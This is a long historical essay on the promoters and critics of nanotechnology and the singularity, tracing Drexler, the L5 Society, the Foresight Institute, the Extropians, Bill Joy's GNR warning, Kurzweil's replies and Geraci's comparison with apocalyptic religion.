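Drexler had learned how to promote an unbuilt technology before he wrote about molecules. In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, asked his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technical civilisation. He decided it was not, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet takes so much energy. He designed large sealed settlements that would float in space and maintain their own ecology. He estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme, though McCray notes that this estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions.

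In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, published *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that expanding economies would exhaust the Earth's resources. O'Neill's plan for settlements in space responded to this fear by offering room and energy beyond the Earth. Drexler disliked the talk of limits too. As an MIT undergraduate he worked as O'Neill's research assistant, and between 1975 and 1982 he published articles on asteroid mining and on solar sails, thin sheets that sunlight would push through space.

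Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, both followers of O'Neill, founded the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona. Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?* dates the founding to 1975. They named the society after a point near the Moon's orbit where gravitational forces balance, so that a colony could stay in place. It never had more than about 5,000 members. More than two-thirds were under 35, most were single men and about 70 per cent had degrees. Reason reports that Drexler served on its board.

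McCray calls O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers", his word for people who combine a vision of a changed society with detailed engineering studies. Both men worked out designs that nobody could yet build, wrote books for general readers and sought money outside the usual government channels. O'Neill's *The High Frontier* (1977) came out nine years before *Engines*, so there is good evidence that Drexler learned his method from O'Neill. Little evidence connects Moravec with the society, although he shared its interest in space. His 1986 manuscript had a passage on skyhooks, which are cables for lifting cargo into orbit. McCarthy liked the passage but thought it had little to do with the rest of the book.

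Some of the movement's admirers had already combined its aims with others. After his release from prison in 1976, the former LSD advocate Timothy Leary promoted a programme he called SMI²LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. O'Neill kept his distance, but Leary's slogan shows that people in California were combining these three ambitions a decade before *Engines of Creation* discussed them.

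### The MIT group and the Foresight Institute

Supporters of nanotechnology first organised at MIT, where the Nanotechnology Study Group met twice a month at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and published a newsletter. Garfinkel, who came across the group as a student, recalled that its members were computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. They assumed that if one design for a molecular machine failed, another would work, and they spent their time on how such machines would affect medicine, industry and war. Their choice of topics helps explain why chemists' objections did not reach general readers until 1990.

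Drexler and Peterson moved to California in 1985 and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto the next year. They recruited first from the space movement, but wanted to avoid some of the problems they had seen in it. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped them, told McCray that they did not want another mass movement like L5. Software entrepreneurs funded the institute, including John Walker of Autodesk, who read *Engines* and saw a future market for programs that could design molecules. Mitchell Kapor was also an early donor, though he later bet against Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

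In spring 1988 Drexler taught a course on nanotechnology at Stanford University. Martin Rinard, a graduate student who took it, reviewed it for CDA News. He accepted that Drexler's machines would probably work if someone built them and the mathematical models were roughly right. Drexler left wide margins for error, and chose mechanical computers over faster electronic ones because they were easier to analyse. But Rinard found the steps leading to the first assembler too sketchy to judge, and thought machines that reversed ageing were far-fetched.

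The institute held its first major conference at Stanford in October 1989, with help from the Global Business Network, a consultancy that the writer Stewart Brand had helped start. Brand had also joined the institute's board. From 1993 the institute awarded Feynman prizes for work on atomically precise construction, and some winners were university and company researchers.

The futurist Richard Slaughter objected to the Foresight Institute's methods. In an essay on the website of Foresight International, he praised Drexler for considering a technology's dangers before it existed. But he thought the institute confused foresight with advocacy, because it promoted nanotechnology while claiming to help the public prepare for it. He argued that by calling the technology inevitable, Drexler skipped the question of whether people needed it. Drexler denied being an advocate. In his 1990 reply to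 Garfinkel, he said he wanted people to understand nanotechnology because competition would bring it about anyway. This does not fully answer Slaughter, because it relies on the claim of inevitability that he was questioning.

In 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world and asked how far work on molecular machinery might have advanced by 2010. Drexler said that he could calculate how such machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer, that large-scale applications within fifteen years (by 2007) would not be surprising.

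More people adopted Drexler's term "nanotechnology" than accepted his argument. Drexler said in 2006 that researchers in existing fields attracted much more interest when they called their work nanotechnology. The organisers of the American government's nanotechnology programme then kept his proposals out of it. McCray agrees that they largely ignored Drexler, but thinks he helped to interest policymakers in the subject. McCray suggests that without Drexler, thousands of researchers might still have done the same work under another name.

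McCray's history is more reliable on these organisations than on the singularity itself, because his main subjects are O'Neill and Drexler, not Vinge or Moravec. Times Higher Education's review, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, judged the material on O'Neill stronger than that on Drexler, whose story was still unfolding. McCray's emphasis on California needs some qualification, because L5 began in Arizona, Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, and Minsky, Kurzweil and the MIT group were in Massachusetts. He argues that California offered the promoters of these ideas money, industries and an audience, but does not claim that the ideas could have arisen only there.

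### Magazines, cryonics and the Extropians

A few magazines brought the separate forecasts to the same readers. *Omni*, which sold more than a million copies a month at its peak in the early 1980s, printed Vinge's article in 1983 and ran a cover story on Drexler's ideas in 1986. Brand had promoted O'Neill's colonies in his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly* in the 1970s, and his 1977 book about them included two essays by Drexler. The magazine's successor, *Whole Earth Review*, published the debate between Drexler and Garfinkel in 1990 and Vinge's essay in 1993.

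Brand printed critics as well as supporters. In January 1990, Garfinkel told Brand that he did not believe in nanotechnology, and Brand invited him to explain why. The editor Kevin Kelly wrote in his introduction to the debate that there had been no public criticism of the proposal until then.

People interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, could preserve a body but had no convincing account of how anyone would repair it. They followed Drexler because his molecular machines offered one. *Cryonics*, the newsletter of the American organisation Alcor, mentioned molecular engineering as a possible way to repair bodies two years before *Engines* appeared, and Drexler gave talks at cryonics conferences. According to McCray, this support made it harder for him to win over academic scientists.

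The science writer Ed Regis wrote about many of these people in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), a humorous book about scientists with extreme ambitions. His subjects include Drexler, Moravec, Keith Henson of L5 and the cryonicists of Alcor. Its readers could see molecular machines, uploaded minds and space settlement as parts of a single programme, although their inventors had developed them separately.

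The Extropians, a movement that favoured life extension, human enhancement and rapid technical progress, made such a programme explicit. Max More (later chief executive of Alcor) and Tom Morrow, two young philosophers in California, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an electronic mailing list followed in 1991. The list let readers pass on news of the older writers' work before it appeared in print. In April 1997, for instance, a member forwarded *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997), a review of a book that Moravec had not yet managed to publish. Tom Easton, the book columnist of *Analog*, had written the review a couple of years earlier and shelved it when the original publisher cancelled the book.

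By the early 1990s, Vinge's word was also circulating among people who knew Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing. According to the acknowledgements on the Foresight Institute's website, Marc Stiegler, who had used "Singularity" in a 1989 story, read a draft of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. Brand and Bennett also read drafts.

The Extropians shared an interest in the singularity, but not all of them believed in it, and these circles also produced some of the best criticism. The online edition of *Extropy* published the comments on Vinge's argument that Robin Hanson collected in 1998, including More's prediction of a surge and Hanson's own doubts about runaway growth.

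### From Singularitarians to AI safety

In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" to mean a person who believed in the concept of a singularity. The word later also came to mean an activist who tries to bring the singularity about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to establish the second meaning. In 1996, aged seventeen, he published "Staring into the Singularity" online, which contains the version of the speed explosion that Hutter later quoted. He thought at the time that people should reach the singularity as soon as possible. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he described it as a natural, non-mystical event that was possible and desirable, and said Singularitarians should work towards it.

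Any such activist has to reject the "unknowable" part of Vinge's argument, for the practical reason Bostrom gave. Yudkowsky therefore needed to be able to predict at least whether superhuman minds would treat people well. At first he assumed that very intelligent machines would.

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help create powerful AI. Within about eight months he began to doubt that high intelligence would make a machine benevolent. He turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a friendly one, and the institute's work shifted in the same direction. His main problem was now a version of Good's condition that the machine be docile.

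In May 2006 the institute helped organise a Singularity Summit at Stanford, where Kurzweil, Drexler, More and Yudkowsky spoke. In 2009 Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced a separate organisation, Singularity University, to teach executives and students about rapidly improving technologies. It was based at NASA's Ames Research Center, which had helped host O'Neill's summer study of space settlements in 1975.

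Yudkowsky's institute, by contrast, concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In 2025 Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman machines.

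## Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a single frame

The Extropians looked forward to thinking robots, molecular machines and much longer lives. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in a long essay in the magazine *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might instead make people extinct. He grouped the three under the abbreviation GNR, which Kurzweil later used to explain how the singularity would come about.

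### Where the abbreviation came from

In 1986 Drexler paired assemblers with AI and treated genetic engineering only as a route to assemblers. The label GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, puts the three fields side by side and seems to be Joy's own. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, contrasted GNR with NBC, the military abbreviation for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The programmer Hal Finney called GNR Joy's coinage in a mailing-list message of 2 April 2000, headed *Re: Event on April 1*, and Kurzweil (2000) described it as Joy's label that October in *Promise and Peril*. Both men had followed these subjects for years and would probably have recognised an older term, but neither was writing a history of it, so an earlier use remains possible.

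Finney disliked the label because he thought only genetic engineering frightened the public. In his view, Joy was attaching remote worries about nanotechnology and robots to a current worry about modified food. He also pointed out that the G in GNR is an update of the B in NBC, since genetic engineering is the modern way to make biological weapons.

### How Joy became alarmed

Joy dated his anxiety to a conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. He later read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published.

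One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy most. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, but Kurzweil did not name him until the page after the quotation. Kaczynski considered what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. If the machines made their own decisions, people would come to depend on them so much that turning them off would amount to suicide. If people kept control, a small elite would own the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning.

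He found more of it in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years once the Isthmus of Panama joined the two continents. He wrote that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could afford. He added that governments could use taxes to keep people in comfort on the robots' output, perhaps for a long while.

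Joy changed his mind about nanotechnology twice. He had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and at the Foresight Institute's 1989 conference he said that researchers could not ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, judged the dangers greater than Drexler had, and thought the breakthrough to assemblers would probably come within 20 years. Molecular electronics was weak evidence for that forecast even at the time, because a molecule that works as a switch does not build anything.

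### Why Joy thought GNR differed from older weapons

Joy's main argument has four steps:

1. Engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying machine can become many.
2. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes usually required large-scale work. GNR would require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to use it.
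3. Individuals and small groups could therefore cause destruction that only states had been capable of. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
4. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons mostly in their own laboratories. Companies were developing GNR for profit, which would make it much harder to contain.

The first step does not separate new weapons from old ones, because living microbes used as weapons also copy themselves. Finney's remark about the letter B applies here. The second step is stronger, at least for genetics. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York made infectious poliovirus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. In 2018 a Canadian group published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The work had cost about $100,000.

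But these were trained virologists, with laboratory skills that written knowledge alone doesn't provide. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin but harmed nobody with either. It later killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. Joy was right that the necessary resources were shrinking, but he exaggerated how far they had shrunk when he wrote of "knowledge alone".

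### Copying in a microbe, an assembler and a robot

Joy's grouping depends on self-replication, but that term covers very different processes. The table compares how long a single machine or organism would take to multiply to about a billion, which requires 30 doublings. The doubling time for robots is an assumption made for comparison.

| What is copied | What copying requires | Doubling time | Time to reach a billion |
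|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacterium | Food, warmth and water | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Free-standing assembler, as Drexler imagined it in 1986 | Suitable chemicals, energy and a tape of instructions | 1,000 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| Robot | Mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations | 1 year | 30 years |

Of the two replicators, the bacterium and the molecular assembler, only the bacterium exists. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle treat living things as the most obvious proof that replication is possible at the molecular scale. This does not prove that an assembler could live off the biosphere, because bacteria have had billions of years to adapt to what they eat. Bacteria also mutate and evolve, whereas engineers could design an assembler's instructions so that copying errors stop it from working.

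A robot cannot copy itself the way a bacterium does. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble robots for more than twenty years, but other companies supply the metal, motors and chips. A whole industrial economy would have to replicate, and its growth would be slow enough for people to notice and interrupt at many points. By this comparison, the largest step in Joy's argument is the move from one intelligent robot to a robot species, which he called "only a small step".

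Anyone with access to a suitable computer can copy an AI program in minutes. Once the copies fill the available computers, their number can grow no faster than factories can make new chips. They spread more like a computer virus than a plague, and Joy himself thought that uncontrolled copying on a network could at worst disable the network.

Joy also cited the 1996 discovery of a protein fragment, 32 amino acids long, that speeds up its own production. He took it as a sign that self-replication might be more common than people thought, and harder to control. But the fragment makes copies of itself by joining two shorter pieces that chemists have already made. Because it depends on a supply of prepared parts, it is poor evidence for replicators that could escape.

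### Kurzweil's three revolutions

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil turned GNR from a list of dangers into a sequence of "three overlapping revolutions". Genetics would let people reprogram their biology, and nanotechnology would let them rebuild their bodies and surroundings molecule by molecule. He considered robotics the most important of the three, but wrote that the real issue was strong AI, artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. He gave little weight to robot bodies because he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would find its own ways to act on the physical world.

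In his account each revolution solves problems that the previous one left behind and creates a worse danger of its own.

| Revolution | When Kurzweil expected it | New danger | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Under way in 2005, with its peak in the 2010s | Engineered viruses | Antiviral drugs, then nanobots |
| Nanotechnology | Medical nanobots between about 2025 and 2030 | Nanobots that copy themselves | Strong AI |
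| Robotics, meaning strong AI | Human level by 2029 | Hostile AI | None that he could guarantee |

Nanobots are robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Kurzweil expected them to destroy viruses and cancer cells, repair DNA and reverse ageing. They would also scan the brain from inside, which would help engineers copy its methods in AI. He thought people his age could stay alive by using the medicine of 2005 until biotechnology improved, and then biotechnology until nanobots were ready. He was taking 250 supplement pills a day for this reason.

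Kurzweil's dates do not fit this sequence very well. He wrote that nanobot defences would end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s, but he also said that nanobots would become feasible by about 2030. He expected human-level AI in 2029, so brain scans by nanobots could hardly have contributed much to it. He called the revolutions overlapping, which allows for some of this, but his dates have nanotechnology and AI arriving together, which leaves no time to use one to prepare for the other.

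Kurzweil also joined the three fields for a different reason from Joy's. He saw each of them as control over information, and therefore as subject to his law of accelerating returns. The human genome has about 3.2 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, which gives

3.2 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 800 million bytes

Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce the human genome to between 30 and 100 million bytes, about the size of an ordinary program in 2005. The arithmetic is right, but the size of a program does not show how hard it is to change safely. A genome acts through the chemistry of cells, and researchers have to discover its effects by experiment. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to be able to simulate protein folding around the time his book came out. Reliable prediction of protein shapes came in 2020 with AlphaFold,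 which learned from examples instead of simulating the atoms.

### The American report on converging technologies

Between Joy's essay and Kurzweil's book, officials in Washington proposed another grouping, NBIC, which combined nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It appeared in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Its editors were Mihail Roco, who led the government's nanotechnology programme, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the foundation.

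Roco and Bainbridge joined the four fields because all of them could draw on an understanding of matter at the scale of nanometres, which is the scale of molecules, the working parts of nerve cells and the smallest transistors. This link did not depend on self-replication, and robots appeared only as applications of the four sciences. The report also had a different purpose, which was to recommend research that would make people healthier and more capable. It considered fast, direct links between brains and machines possible within twenty years. By 2025 surgeons had implanted such links in only a small number of patients.

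NBIC and GNR overlap most in biology and nanotechnology, but even these terms cover different work in each. Making tiny particles for a drug counts as nanotechnology in the 2002 report but contributes little to the molecular machines that worried Joy. Administrators and writers grouped the same sciences differently for different purposes, so an official programme for converging technologies does not confirm that GNR is one process.

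### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy considered two other responses before he proposed relinquishment, which means giving up lines of research that are too dangerous. The first was to settle other planets quickly. He objected that most people would stay behind and that the settlers might take the danger with them. The second was to build defences. Drexler had suggested an "active shield" made of molecular machines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He expected shields against engineered organisms and robots to have similar faults.

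That left relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realised that these weapons would be expensive to invent but easy for others to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the policy to other states. Joy wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and report violations. He also wanted governments to check compliance much as they did for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale.

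The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent for relinquishment than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors to detect this, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have provided some. The countries that did comply gave up weapons but kept studying the diseases, so they did not relinquish knowledge in Joy's sense. Joy admitted that GNR would be harder to police than the atomic bomb, because commercial and military research would look alike and inspections would intrude on people's privacy and expose companies' secrets.

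Joy's readers disagreed about how much technological development he wanted to stop. A paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) took him to mean that people should develop no molecular machines of this kind. It reported that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had joined his call for a moratorium. According to a news story from a 2000 conference where Joy spoke, relayed by the Foresight Institute, some people had misinterpreted him as wanting to ban certain kinds of research. Joy had written of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" but never listed them. He had also written of limiting knowledge, so it was reasonable to read him as wanting bans of some kind.

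### Kurzweil's case for defences

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. Kaczynski wanted to abandon all modern technology, and Kurzweil thought Joy wanted to abandon whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

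Kurzweil gave several arguments against giving up a whole field. He wrote that nanotechnology results from a long trend towards smaller parts in every industry, so there is no single project to stop. He also argued that a ban would drive research underground, where terrorists might be the only people with the necessary skills, and leave responsible researchers without the tools to build defences. In 2005 he added that a broad ban would require a worldwide totalitarian government and would probably fail even then.

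Kurzweil also emphasised what patients would lose, claiming that each year's delay in treating heart disease led to a million deaths in the United States. Heart disease was killing about 650,000 Americans a year at the time, so even a perfect cure could not have saved that many. His general point still holds, because a ban on engineered treatments would harm people who are already ill, and regulators tend to notice deaths from a new drug more than deaths from its absence.

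Kurzweil's main evidence that defences work was the response to computer viruses. When the first ones appeared, some people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Programmers responded to each new virus, and in 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this strengthened his case, because more people are willing to release a non-lethal virus than a deadly one, and society would put far more effort into responding to a deadly one.

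The comparison leaves out the first victims of an epidemic, who die before the defence is ready and cannot be restored from a backup like a damaged computer. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, which supports Kurzweil's confidence in fast biological design. But by the time Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, the official death toll was about 1.5 million. An engineered virus that spread as easily and killed most of the people it infected would have done far worse damage in those eleven months.

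Kurzweil's strategy also does not cover strong AI, the technology he considered most powerful. He could point to a stronger technology that would contain engineered viruses and nanobots, but he had no such answer for AI. He wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and that nobody could yet devise a method certain to give future AI human values. On this point his position was not much more comforting than Joy's. When Yudkowsky and Soares called for a halt to superhuman AI in 2025, they were in effect proposing relinquishment of the R in GNR.

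### The social institutions that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought both sides paid too little attention to society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused technical forecasters of tunnel vision. They wrote that forecasters extrapolate a technology on its own and overlook the courts, governments, markets and protest movements that change its direction. In their view, forecasters also count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

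Brown and Duguid's favourite example was nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they recalled that in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had predicted household reactors and family nuclear rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Technical problems, public protest and regulation had held the industry back. Brown and Duguid thought genetic engineering had met the same resistance. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from it and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other growers' crops.

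Nuclear power is a poor test of Joy's argument, however, because a power station is large, expensive and easy to find. Joy feared technologies that a few people could use without asking anyone. A consumer boycott can put pressure on a seed company but not on someone who intends to release a disease. Even in farming, resistance to genetically modified crops had mixed results. According to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes these crops, farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and 190 million in 2019. Golden Rice, a strain modified to supply vitamin A, fared worse. Kurzweil complained in 2005 that activists had delayed it by at least five years. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, but a court there halted cultivation in 2024.

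Brown and Duguid also doubted that Joy's robots were coming. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning or common sense of a five-year-old. This was a fair description of 2000, but it stopped being a reason for calm about two decades later, when AI programs learned to use language fluently. Their better argument was that warnings can prevent what they predict, which would make Joy's essay part of the social response he thought was missing. Malthus and H. G. Wells had expected society not to change as disaster approached, but people who heard such warnings acted on them.

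Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that nobody can judge a technology in advance. In remarks reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he said that people still cannot tell whether cars have done more good than harm. But Joy only had to identify technologies that might kill everyone, not weigh every cost and benefit. And people who cannot foresee a technology's consequences have no better grounds for going ahead with it than for stopping.

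### Guidelines for machines that copy themselves

Nanotechnology researchers had begun to write rules before Joy's essay appeared. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June 2000, about ten weeks after the essay. The guidelines came from a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the Foresight Institute lists Drexler, Peterson and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle among the attendees. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the safeguards back to *Engines of Creation*. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring earlier thought about these technologies. The charge was only partly fair, since Joy had discussed Drexler's safeguards and found them naive.

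The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers were also to make replicators traceable, avoid designs that could evolve, and share the technology only with people who accepted the guidelines. The institute suggested two technical ways to prevent uncontrolled copying. A replicator could require a material that does not occur in nature, or it could depend on instructions that a central computer sends out for each copy, so that copying stops if the computer stops transmitting. Merkle called the second method the broadcast architecture.

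Kurzweil thought such rules would probably prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks, because a determined designer could remove each safeguard. He also wanted exceptions for probes sent to other stars, which would have to copy themselves, and for defensive nanobots, which might eventually have to do so to keep up with hostile ones. Freitas disagreed about the defensive nanobots and proposed factories that could mass-produce them without giving them the ability to copy themselves.

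Kurzweil pointed out that the broadcast architecture is impossible in living things, which carry their own instructions. The other method, making replicators depend on an artificial nutrient, was devised for hypothetical machines, but biologists have since used it on microbes, which already posed a risk of escape. In 2015 two American groups altered the bacterium *E. coli* so that it could not survive without an artificial amino acid.

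Biology also supplied the best precedents for fine-grained relinquishment. In the mid-1970s geneticists paused some gene-splicing experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on how to contain them. Kurzweil wrote that thirty years had passed without a reported accident. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, went further in the journal *Science* and urged researchers not to create them. Such bacteria would be made of mirror images of natural molecules and might therefore escape immune systems and predators. The proposal is close to what Joy had asked for, because it would give up a self-replicating technology before anyone had made it work, but it covers only one kind of organism.

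### The three fields in 2025 and 2026

Genetics has advanced faster in the laboratory than in medicine. Reading the first human genome cost billions of dollars, and by 2025 reading one cost a few hundred. Regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a precise method of editing genes, in late 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, within months of his birth, with a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his mutation alone. Kurzweil had expected that between 2015 and 2025 biotechnology would gain the means to stop, and in many cases reverse, every disease and ageing process, but it could do this for very few of them.

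Joy had allowed nanotechnology until 2020 to produce the first assembler, but nobody has built one yet. He had also expected molecular electronics to become an enormously profitable industry within ten years, which did not happen. He had relied on it to make computers a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000. Ordinary silicon chips have come fairly close to that pace without it. A home computer of 2000 could do about a billion operations a second, and the $999 graphics card of 2025 does about 56,000 times as many. At that rate, the ratio would reach about 500,000 in 2030.

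How far robotics has progressed depends on whether the word means physical robots or AI. By 2026 AI programs could hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, while general-purpose robots were only starting to appear in homes. Kurzweil's use of R to mean AI has therefore held up better than Joy's picture of a robot species. But Kurzweil was wrong to expect brain-scanning nanobots first, since AI advanced this far without them.

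If GNR were a single process, an advance in one field should advance the others. Computing has done this for genetics. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Nothing similar has happened for assemblers, although engineers have had the same computers. The fields are linked, but mainly through computing's effect on the others, and the three have not advanced in the order Kurzweil described.

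The lack of nanotechnology, the middle stage, matters most for Kurzweil's plan of defence. AI can already help to design viruses, but the nanobots that were supposed to destroy dangerous ones in the 2020s do not exist, so governments and companies have to rely on vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on who orders DNA. These are slower than the defences Kurzweil promised, and they depend on the social institutions that Brown and Duguid accused Joy of overlooking.

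## How historians and critics explain the idea's appeal

Moravec and Kurzweil offered readers a kind of immortality, while Joy and Yudkowsky warned of extinction. Historians and critics have tried to explain why such extreme forecasts found so many followers. McCray attributed this partly to the promoters' magazines, donors and organisations. Other writers have pointed to religion, eugenics and beliefs about history. Some of these explanations concern where the ideas came from, and others why people accepted them. Critics have often treated both kinds as evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

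### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, calls the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI". An apocalypse, in the original sense, is a text that reveals God's plans. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) relied mainly on *Mind Children*, *Robot*, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. He compared these books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings, including 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

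In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) listed three common features: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) added a fourth, a universe divided in two.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided universe | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
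| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget and die |
| New world | God establishes a purified kingdom | Machine intelligence spreads through the universe |
| New bodies | People receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

The ancient writers expected the change soon and believed that God had already decided on it. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected it soon, but put evolution in God's place. Geraci also found a counterpart to the resurrection of the dead in Moravec's suggestion that future minds with enough computing power could recreate past people by simulating them. The order of events is similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec expected people to enjoy a comfortable retirement before machines replaced biological life.

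Kurzweil was open about the idea's likeness to religion. He described his work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote that people needed a new religion. Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The comparison fits Vinge and Drexler less well. Vinge thought the singularity might kill everyone, and Drexler expected progress to stop at physical limits. Geraci and Robinson mention them only as minor contributors. Moravec and Kurzweil also differed from the ancient writers in wanting to escape bodily limits that nobody had caused, rather than promising justice through God's defeat of the powers that made good people suffer.

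Geraci writes that belief in uploading and transcendent machines results from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture, and doesn't just resemble them. Almost all the writers he studied reject the God of the Bible, so the influence would have to come from the culture around them, where it is hard to trace. The features in the table are also so general that a revolutionary political party could match most of them, since it too divides the world in two, feels alienated from the present and promises a better society with better people.

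Geraci's best evidence for a religious cause is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in natural and manufactured objects, and priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. Geraci found that religion in Japan helped people welcome robots into ordinary life without any promise of escape from the body. This suggests that a country's religion affects how people think about machines, but the two cultures also differ in their industries and fiction, and Geraci called the work on Japan a tentative first step.

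### Geraci's fieldwork

Geraci developed the argument of his article in a book, *Apocalyptic AI*, drawing on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online world where people meet through animated figures. He also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon after Moravec had left. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction.

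In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalled an email in which Moravec said he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. Moravec was then working for Seegrid, a company that designed warehouse robots. Geraci's account of why Moravec made his forecasts therefore seems to rely mostly on Moravec's published work.

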